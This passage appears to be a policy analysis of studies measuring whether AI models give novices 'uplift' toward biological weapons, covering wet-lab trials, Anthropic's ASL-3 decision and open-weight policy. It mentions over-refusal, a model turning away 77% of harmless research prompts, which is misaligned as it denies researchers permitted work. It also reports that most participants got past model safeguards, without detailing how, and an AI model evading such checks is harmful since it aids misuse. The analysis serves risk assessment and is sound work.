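Published criticism of this line of argument has focused on tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that some know-how can't be put into words. Some of it is habit that people don't know they have, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a new site, the staff there had detailed protocols and samples, but they took five years to succeed and needed scientists from the original institute to come and work alongside them. A novice also can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong.

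The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions weren't enough even for professionals. It is less clear how far it applies to a lone attacker using a virus that spreads by itself, because that attacker wouldn't need industrial production. Soviet staff also couldn't get answers to their questions from a written protocol, as an attacker could from an AI model, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that no amount of explanation replaces practice.

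A laboratory experiment can test part of this dispute. In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a protein, a harmless three-day task. Five used the internet without AI, and the other five also used ChatGPT o1. Anyone who failed could try once more.

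| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed by laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

For the first attempts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.52, and a small-sample confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse with ChatGPT to 73 points better. With one success in the control group, the result would have been significant only if all five ChatGPT users had succeeded.

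Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that the results were consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it. They also noted that staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what people could do alone, and that the task was too easy, since most of the control group eventually finished it. Participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. In earlier trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound told people to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have.

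Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller wet-lab study, which the company ran in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than many people thought.

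That inference is reasonable for simple procedures, and the Los Alamos results are consistent with it. But if novices can succeed with the internet alone, a model has less to add. Evidence that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier therefore suggests that an attack is more feasible but that a model's marginal risk is smaller, so both sides can cite it. Neither study used a task hard enough to show whether a model helps when the internet isn't enough.

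### From showing uplift to failing to rule it out

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described large-scale risks from near-future models as "increasingly hard to rule out". In May, Anthropic acted on that basis when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Filters block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls help prevent theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the protections are for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

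Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 was such a model. It acted because its safety policy allowed it to keep the older, lighter protections only if it could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. If it was "unable to make the required showing", it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky.

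This reversed the burden of proof that NTIA had adopted in 2024. Under Anthropic's rule, an inconclusive study leads to stricter safeguards.

Anthropic did have some evidence of uplift. In a trial resembling RAND's, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Consultants from Deloitte scored the plans.

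| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but the company thought it was too close to the limit to be sure. That was sensible with groups this small. If the ± figures are 95% margins of error, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 5.4, which includes both thresholds. If they are standard deviations, the range narrows to about 1.8 to 4.1 but still extends above 2.8.

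The thresholds are hard to assess. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the control group's score would be 125%, and that Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If that score had been 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio of 3.15.

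Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, the best of Opus 4's five attempts scored 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and below the threshold of 27. Every participant in the planning trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake.

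Anthropic later called the trial an important update to RAND's 2023 experiment, which had found no significant difference. The new result was more alarming, and the models were much stronger. But the tasks, scoring and participants also differed, so the two studies don't show how much of the change came from the models.

### Can anyone meet the standard?

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary filter. Anthropic also said that assessing a model takes longer as it nears a threshold, and that it wanted to test its protections before it needed them. Ho and Berg thought the published tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. In their view, a low benchmark score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous. They still found Anthropic's decision "largely justified" because the tests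 made the danger plausible.

That asymmetry is also why critics can say the standard is impossible to meet. Once models score high on the available tests, a developer has no way left to rule out the danger. Ho and Berg doubted that even wet-lab trials, the obvious next step, would settle the matter. A simple substitute task in a well-equipped laboratory could exaggerate the danger, while a short trial with ordinary volunteers could understate what a determined attacker would do over months.

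Laboratory trials are also slow. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that Los Alamos had been testing GPT-4o on laboratory tasks since July 2024, and the ten-person pilot appeared 17 months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called comprehensive studies rare, expensive and legally constrained, and found it unclear whether existing evaluations understate or overstate the risk. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that testing was falling behind the models.

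Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from worst cases and wants any rules to rest on observation of what scientists can do with AI. But if only a realistic test of the whole path to a weapon would count as proof of danger, the sceptics' standard is nearly as hard to meet as the worst-case one. The evidence is so limited that whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

*Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a news article about the company's February 2026 policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models seemed close to a threshold but nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made regular risk reports central. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model the company assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of tests on the model, reports that Anthropic thought it had probably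 crossed the threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons, but still judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low.

Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4, but it could add filters and keep selling the model. A developer that publishes weights can't make users run a filter, and controls against stealing the weights are pointless if anyone can download them. Applying the ASL-3 standard to open models would therefore amount to banning the open release of any model whose developer can't rule out the danger. That may be the right policy for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it is much more restrictive than the precaution Anthropic took.

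Developers that don't test for uplift also avoid having to announce inconclusive results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers, and only Anthropic had an entry. Those without one included Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which all release open models. The comparison seems to have covered only recent models, since OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study and Ho and Berg mention a trial of Llama 3.

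Some developers use a much easier standard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates a model's biological risk as limited because its contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That baseline rises with each new release, and NTIA's definition of marginal risk has the same problem. Anthropic instead measured success against what people could do with 2023 tools.

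### Turning test results into risk estimates

Another approach is to estimate how much danger a given test result would imply. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, has six inputs:

- the number of people in each of three groups (laboratory biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others);
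- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom someone would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first four inputs give an expected number of attacks per year. Multiplying that number by the chance of an epidemic gives the yearly risk of one, and multiplying again by the number of deaths gives expected deaths per year. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Righetti runs the calculation many times with different values. As a result, the published results don't exactly match a calculation from the rounded inputs.

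In Righetti's main example, a future AI system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%. It also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. To get these figures, Righetti also raises the success rates of the other two groups and doubles the share of graduates who would try.

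The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it. These ranges are so wide that the top of the first is above the central estimate for the second. Six experts and five experienced forecasters gave somewhat lower figures, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but everyone had to guess how many people would attempt such an attack, because no uplift study can measure that.

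The method is more useful for showing where people disagree. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably reject the rise from 1% to 11%, while someone who accepts it could still think far fewer people would try. The estimates assume no new safeguards, which makes them more relevant to open models than to a closed model with strong filters. But they leave out the help that similar closed models would give, so they aren't estimates of marginal risk.

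Righetti also gives researchers a specific effect to look for, a rise from 1% to 11%. A trial would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Los Alamos pilot had five, but a trial run in 2025 and published in 2026 had 153 participants in total.

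## 2026: A large laboratory trial finds no significant uplift

In February 2026, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, published a laboratory trial with about fifteen times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot. Its researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with the models than without them. Eight days later, another team reported that novices with many of the same models had done much better on computer-based biology questions.

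### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

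Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They knew what to produce but got no instructions for how to do it, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tested whether participants could accurately handle small amounts of liquid and measure RNA.

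The trial's design addresses several complaints about earlier studies. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began, a step that would have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's 2024 study. The people judging the samples didn't know who had used a model. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four of its 76 members admitted to using them occasionally anyway, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous answers, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the result than in RAND's study.

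The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the study, and staff at several AI companies helped with it. Hong and colleagues, who have made their analysis plan and code public, say the funders had no authority over the design.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.33 |
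| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.76 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests, like those in OpenAI's 2024 study.

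### How large an effect the trial can exclude

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, five without the models and four with them. Two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead.

In the trial, the success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

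The interval excludes much more when expressed in percentage points, with an upper end of 6.9 points. Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Both gains are far outside the interval. The 10-point rise in Righetti's 2025 example is also outside it, though that example concerned a future AI system and a different task.

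Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means 15 or 20 percentage points, but the trial can't rule out a doubling, which most people would also call large. The summary then gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift. This range comes from a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, but a reader would naturally assume it comes from the completion rates of 5% and 7% given directly before it.

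A sample of 150 people would have given the trial 90% power at the success rates Hong and colleagues expected, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they had thought.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The pooled analysis assumes that the models' effects on the five tasks are related but not identical, so it uses data from all five to estimate the effect on each. This is why it estimates a success rate on the core tasks 1.32 times that of the internet-only group, even though fewer people with models finished them. For a "typical" task of this kind, including ones the trial didn't test, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, provided the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any benefit on such a task at about 86%.

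The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one can inform estimates for the others. That similarity is debatable, since the models seem to have helped much more with cell tasks than with DNA tasks.

The clearest result for a single task was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 80% succeeded with the models and 63% without them (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each involves a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks they tested would set the cut-off at 0.0125, and the result would not be significant. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. That average counts anyone who never succeeded as taking the full eight weeks, so it reflects both how many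 people succeeded and how quickly.

Partial progress also favored the model group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed the step. Because the same people attempted all 22 steps, these results are not independent evidence, as with the five tasks in OpenAI's study. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none. Citing only the 5.2% and 6.6% figures leaves out most of what the trial measured.

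### Much higher scores on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as film, English and psychology answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having LLMs and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without LLMs. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many questions to 13 hours for a virology design task.

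Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models. The effect is large and hard to explain by chance.

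*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, objects that 17% is still low. That is true, but the marking was strict. On many questions, participants had to identify every true statement in a list to get any credit. The commentary also complains that the only task to test dangerous abilities directly had the noisiest results. "Only" is an overstatement, since other questions covered practical work with viruses and other pathogens, but the complaint has some force. On the virology design task, people without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, a difference that wasn't significant. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which may have provided much of the help that a model would have. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

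Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices with only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Scale AI, whose researchers ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, introduced it by saying that an LLM can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. The scores support a narrower claim, that a novice with a model and more time can answer some questions better than an expert without a model.

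### Why both results can be true

Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so the choice of models doesn't explain their different results. The tasks explain much more. Zhang and colleagues' study measured whether novices answered questions correctly. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them (61% compared with 42% on one set of practical biology questions), so a novice could gain a lot just by passing on what a model wrote. In the laboratory trial, participants who got a correct answer from a model still had to carry out the lab work.

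The time allowed also matters. Zhang and colleagues' internet-only participants had a few hours, and their scores barely improved over that time. Active Site's internet-only participants had eight weeks to fail, search again and retry, and more than half eventually grew the cells.

Suppose a laboratory task requires both a sound plan and good technique. With a model, 80% of novices find a sound plan, compared with 40% of those using only the internet, and 10% of each group has the technique. Then 8% succeed with the model and 4% without it. The model doubles the success rate, just as it doubles the share with a sound plan, but with 77 people in each group that is about six successes against three, which is not significant by any standard test. Now suppose that, given eight weeks, 70% of the internet-only group find a sound plan. The success rates become 8% and 7%, and detecting that difference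 reliably would take more than 10,000 people in each group.

Active Site's results are not enough to distinguish these two cases. They do suggest that the 3.5-fold uplift on written questions didn't fully carry over to finished laboratory work, because an increase that large is above the upper end of the trial's interval.

### Is physical skill the real barrier?

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, considers the two studies together and concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. The Connected Ideas Project similarly concluded from the trial that "capability is not impact".

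The results for individual tasks don't fit this neatly. Growing cells depends heavily on manual skill and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with it. Yet it had the highest success rate of the three core tasks, with or without models, and the largest percentage-point gain from using them. The models did worst on assembling DNA, where they were needed largely to supply facts. That task went badly partly because participants lacked correct information, as the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using models requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate.

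Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some techniques better by watching. That seems plausible, but the comparison favors YouTube because participants who found AI helpful could divide their votes among models from three companies.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a co-author of Zhang and colleagues' paper, offers a different account of tacit knowledge in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a survey of the evidence published the week after the trial. He suggests that people call some knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in their head without years of experience. A language model can hold that many facts, so if he is right, models should help most with the tasks that people think of as matters of experience. The cell result is weak evidence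 for this, since it comes from one task and has a p-value of 0.06.

*From Protocol to Pipette* also says that physical skill would matter less if a novice designed an experiment with AI and had trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The abilities Zhang and colleagues measured would then, according to the commentary, become directly usable. This is worth testing, but neither study clearly supports it. The models' designs for assembling DNA were unreliable in the trial, and people with models did no better on the long virology design task. On a shorter coding task, however, Zhang and colleagues found that scores rose from 17% to 78% with models.

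### Weak models or inexperienced users?

The models of mid-2025 may not have been good enough. Hong and colleagues point to the models' errors with DNA sequences and note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer. Or the models may have been good enough, but the participants didn't know how to use them. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's researchers argues that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that many people may be slow to learn what a model can do for them.

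Zhang and colleagues' results support the second explanation. If a model scores higher alone than with a person's help, the person is failing to get or trust answers the model can give.

METR and Hong and colleagues both mention that 40% of the trial's participants with access to AI models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. But that count covers only the OpenAI and Google models, because the Claude records didn't include uploaded files. Claude produced about a quarter of the text that participants got from models, so the share who never uploaded a picture is probably lower than 40%.

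Hong and colleagues also report that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which they take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. They estimate that heavier use went with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). This null result comes from a small group and is consistent with either a substantial benefit or none. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

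If the trial found no significant uplift because participants used the model poorly, the same model could become more dangerous as people learn to use it and build tools around it. A developer that had already published the weights could do little to prevent this.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with a postdoctoral job, for example, already has the technique and may lack only one piece of knowledge. According to Transformer, tests by Google and Anthropic showed that models speed up experts' research but confuse novices.

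Other critics of the novice design add that experts will benefit first, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. In their view, by the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, the warning comes too late. Past attacks lend this view some support. Trained scientists worked on the weapons of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the chief suspect in the American anthrax letters of 2001 was a government biodefence researcher.

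The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a pandemic if they could. That rate gives 300 people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger. This could be true if a novice has almost no chance, so the argument depends on success rates that nobody has measured for a real attack. It also assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to cause a pandemic. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and related fields every year, and attacks remain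 extremely rare.

Expert trials are also harder to run. Experts vary more than novices do, and the differences between, say, a recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in virology could hide the effect of a model. One solution is to give each expert two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare their two results. Half would have to start with the model and half without it, in case the first task helps them with the second. METR wants pilots of expert studies to begin now, and warns that success in original research is harder to define than success on an established procedure.

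The Active Site trial does not show whether AI helps a trained team, though this does not make it a bad test of novices.

### How commentators cited the two studies

*From Protocol to Pipette* reports the completion rates correctly but describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The estimate is for success at a whole task, and Hong and colleagues analysed progress through the steps separately. Transformer accurately reports that the models didn't significantly help, but it gives no interval and doesn't mention the gain in growing cells. It also describes the comparison as between a language model and the internet, although the model group had both.

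Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dangerous information past the models' safeguards. *From Protocol to Pipette* cites this as nearly 90% who "reported no difficulty". However, Zhang and colleagues used AI to label participants' written comments, and 89.6% is the share whose comments didn't mention difficulty. The same labelling found complaints about AI refusals from 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who weren't supposed to be using AI. The published percentages also fit a total of 77 in the model condition, although only 57 people took part in the study. The figure is therefore weak support for the paper's claim that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse.

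Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge. Their participants did no laboratory work, and the paper calls the transfer to physical work an open question.

The laboratory trial's results could also be quoted to raise alarm. Nine novices completed the tasks that Active Site calls necessary to build a virus from scratch, and five of them did it without AI. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and set the tasks separately, so participants didn't have to build on their own earlier results. They warn against concluding that any of these people could set up a laboratory and carry out such a project.

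### What the trial means for open weights

The trial used closed models without safety classifiers, which made them a better stand-in for an open model of the same ability than the restricted models in RAND's study. The match isn't exact. Hong and colleagues don't say that anyone removed the models' trained refusals, and an attacker with the weights could also retrain a model on biology, which nobody did in this trial.

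Supporters of open release can accurately say that the largest public laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices, and that its results exclude a gain of more than about 7 percentage points on the core tasks. But the trial did not show that AI doesn't help, and it did not test experts. Critics can accurately cite the large gain on computer-based questions, but not as a gain in the ability to make a weapon.

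Neither study estimates the marginal risk of open models, because both compared models with the internet alone rather than an open model with a closed one. The laboratory tasks were ordinary biology with harmless materials, so a closed model with all its safeguards would probably have answered most of the same questions. That fits 1a3orn's 2023 argument that closed models would provide much of the same help.

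METR says that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the danger somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not be the only cause. The same forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the novice trial found a five-fold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

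Zhang and colleagues drew a firmer policy conclusion, that developers and governments should either show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen the safeguards before the models become widely accessible. Anthropic had adopted the same burden of proof for its own models in 2025. An open-weight developer could meet it only by showing that its model doesn't make such work meaningfully easier, since users can remove any added safeguards.

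METR's proposal raises a similar difficulty. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using quicker tests in between. If a trial finds a danger, the company can tighten its safeguards after release. METR says this works only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, and an open-weight release is not one of them.

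An open-weight developer would need the evidence before releasing a model's weights. It could run its own trial and wait for the results, or rely on trials of closed models with similar abilities. The second option is cheaper but has the same timing problem as RAND's study. Active Site's results came out six months after its participants finished in August 2025.

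## Whether results from older models still apply to the open models of 2026

The controlled studies published from 2024 to early 2026 all tested models that the best open-weight models have since overtaken on general benchmarks. RAND warned in 2024 that its null result might not hold for future models. Whether an old null result still applies depends on how much more help better models give and on why participants failed. In November 2026, researchers who reexamined the records of Active Site's laboratory trial found that many novices with AI models had failed one task before their laboratory skill could affect the result.

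### What a result on one model implies about others

Suppose that, with the same people, task, tools and safeguards, a more capable model never gives less uplift than a weaker one. If a study finds that one model's uplift lies between L and H, then any weaker model gives at most H, and any stronger model gives at least L.

In Active Site's trial, the interval for the models' effect on the rate of completing all three core tasks ran from a decrease of 9.9 percentage points to an increase of 6.9. If stronger models help novices at least as much as weaker ones, models weaker than those tested should raise the success rate by no more than 6.9 points. Stronger models shouldn't lower it by more than 9.9 points, but the result gives no upper limit on how much they could raise it.

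A clear positive result, by contrast, also applies to stronger models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored about 5% on biology questions without models and about 12% with them, taking the low end of the estimated range. A stronger model should therefore help similar novices score at least 12% on the same questions.

Safeguards matter here because users can remove them from open-weight models. One of the two models RAND tested refused many questions, so the study's 2024 null result isn't reliable evidence even about less capable open models. Active Site's trial is a better guide because it ran without safety classifiers.

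### Does a better model always help more?

The best test of the assumption would be to give similar people the same task with successive generations of models. The evidence so far is patchy. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored higher than those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but both models were from the same generation. On the company's questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 scored one question lower than the model before it, which could easily be chance but doesn't show a steady rise either.

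Better scores for a model also don't translate directly into better results for its users. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with o3 and other leading models did not finish significantly more of the core tasks than novices with only the internet. Some tasks left little room for improvement. For example, 78% of the internet-only group passed the liquid-handling task, so a model could have raised the pass rate by at most 22 percentage points.

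Safeguards can reduce the help a closed model gives even as its ability rises. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes RefusalBench, a test that put 141 biology prompts to 19 leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless research prompts, up from 33% for the previous version, and was no better at catching the risky ones. A trial comparing those two versions might well have found that uplift fell. That result would be weak evidence about open models, because users can remove their safeguards. The assumption that better models help more is therefore safer for open models than for closed ones.

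Rejecting the assumption that more capable models provide at least as much uplift as weaker ones would not justify continued reliance on old null results. Without that assumption, a null result for one model doesn't limit the uplift expected from weaker models either, and each model would need its own trial.

Queen and Zou (2026) looked more generally at how quickly findings about language models go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, they retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 22 findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations.

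A null result in an uplift study is partly a finding about what models fail to do, the kind of finding that most often stopped holding for newer models. The comparison is limited because Queen and Zou could repeat each test by running the same setup on a newer model, while the result of a laboratory trial also depends on the novices, whose manual skill doesn't improve with each release.

### Recounting the DNA task

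Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Active Site's trial measured how many novices finished each task. Those success rates alone can't show whether the novices lacked manual skill or the models of mid-2025 were too weak. Finding out why some novices failed required reading their notebooks and chat logs.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) did this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project between SecureBio and RAND. They looked at DNA assembly, the task on which the models had done worst. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. This part needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with it.

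Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count using the final attempt recorded in each person's notebook.

| People in the model group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
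| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Produced the right DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those assumed able to succeed | 21% | 41% |

After the recount, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory. That is about three in five, down from nearly four in five in the original count. The laboratory work was still hard, but poor choices beforehand had eliminated more people than the original count showed.

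With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 41% runs from about 26% to 59%. Counting final attempts could also push the figure up. If someone chose the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the pieces and switched to others, the recount would record a bad choice, although the first failure was one of technique. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly call 41% the highest the success rate could be.

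The recounted figures of 33, 29 and 41% all describe people who had models. Measuring uplift would require matching figures for the internet-only group, in which 14 of 76 people produced the right DNA. If 34 of those 76 had used a workable approach, the success rate among those 34 in the laboratory would also have been 41%. The models would then have made no difference to the laboratory work and slightly reduced the number of workable plans. If only 20 had used a workable approach, the internet-only group would have been much better at the laboratory work. The recount leaves the trial's main result unchanged, because it doesn't alter how many people in either group succeeded.

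The findings of Rodriguez and colleagues change what one should expect from better models. The 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made. They also coped much better with badly written prompts, which is important for novices, who often don't know what to ask.

Suppose a newer model had led all 60 people who requested materials to a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have produced the right DNA, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at laboratory work. A trial of the same size would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference between 32% and the internet-only group's 18%.

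The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been even harder to detect. As Active Site explains, the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each one. If the DNA success rate doubled and nothing else changed, the share finishing all three would rise from 5.2% to about 10%, compared with 6.6% for the internet-only group. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take more than 800 people in each group. A repeat of the trial could therefore produce a null result even if the model fixed the most obvious failure in the original.

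Only a study with new participants can show whether novices would follow the better advice, and how many would then fail in the lab. Old chat logs are of limited use because a person who gets a different answer will ask a different next question. To inform the debate over open weights, researchers would also need to test whether open models, and not only the best closed ones, avoid the same mistakes.

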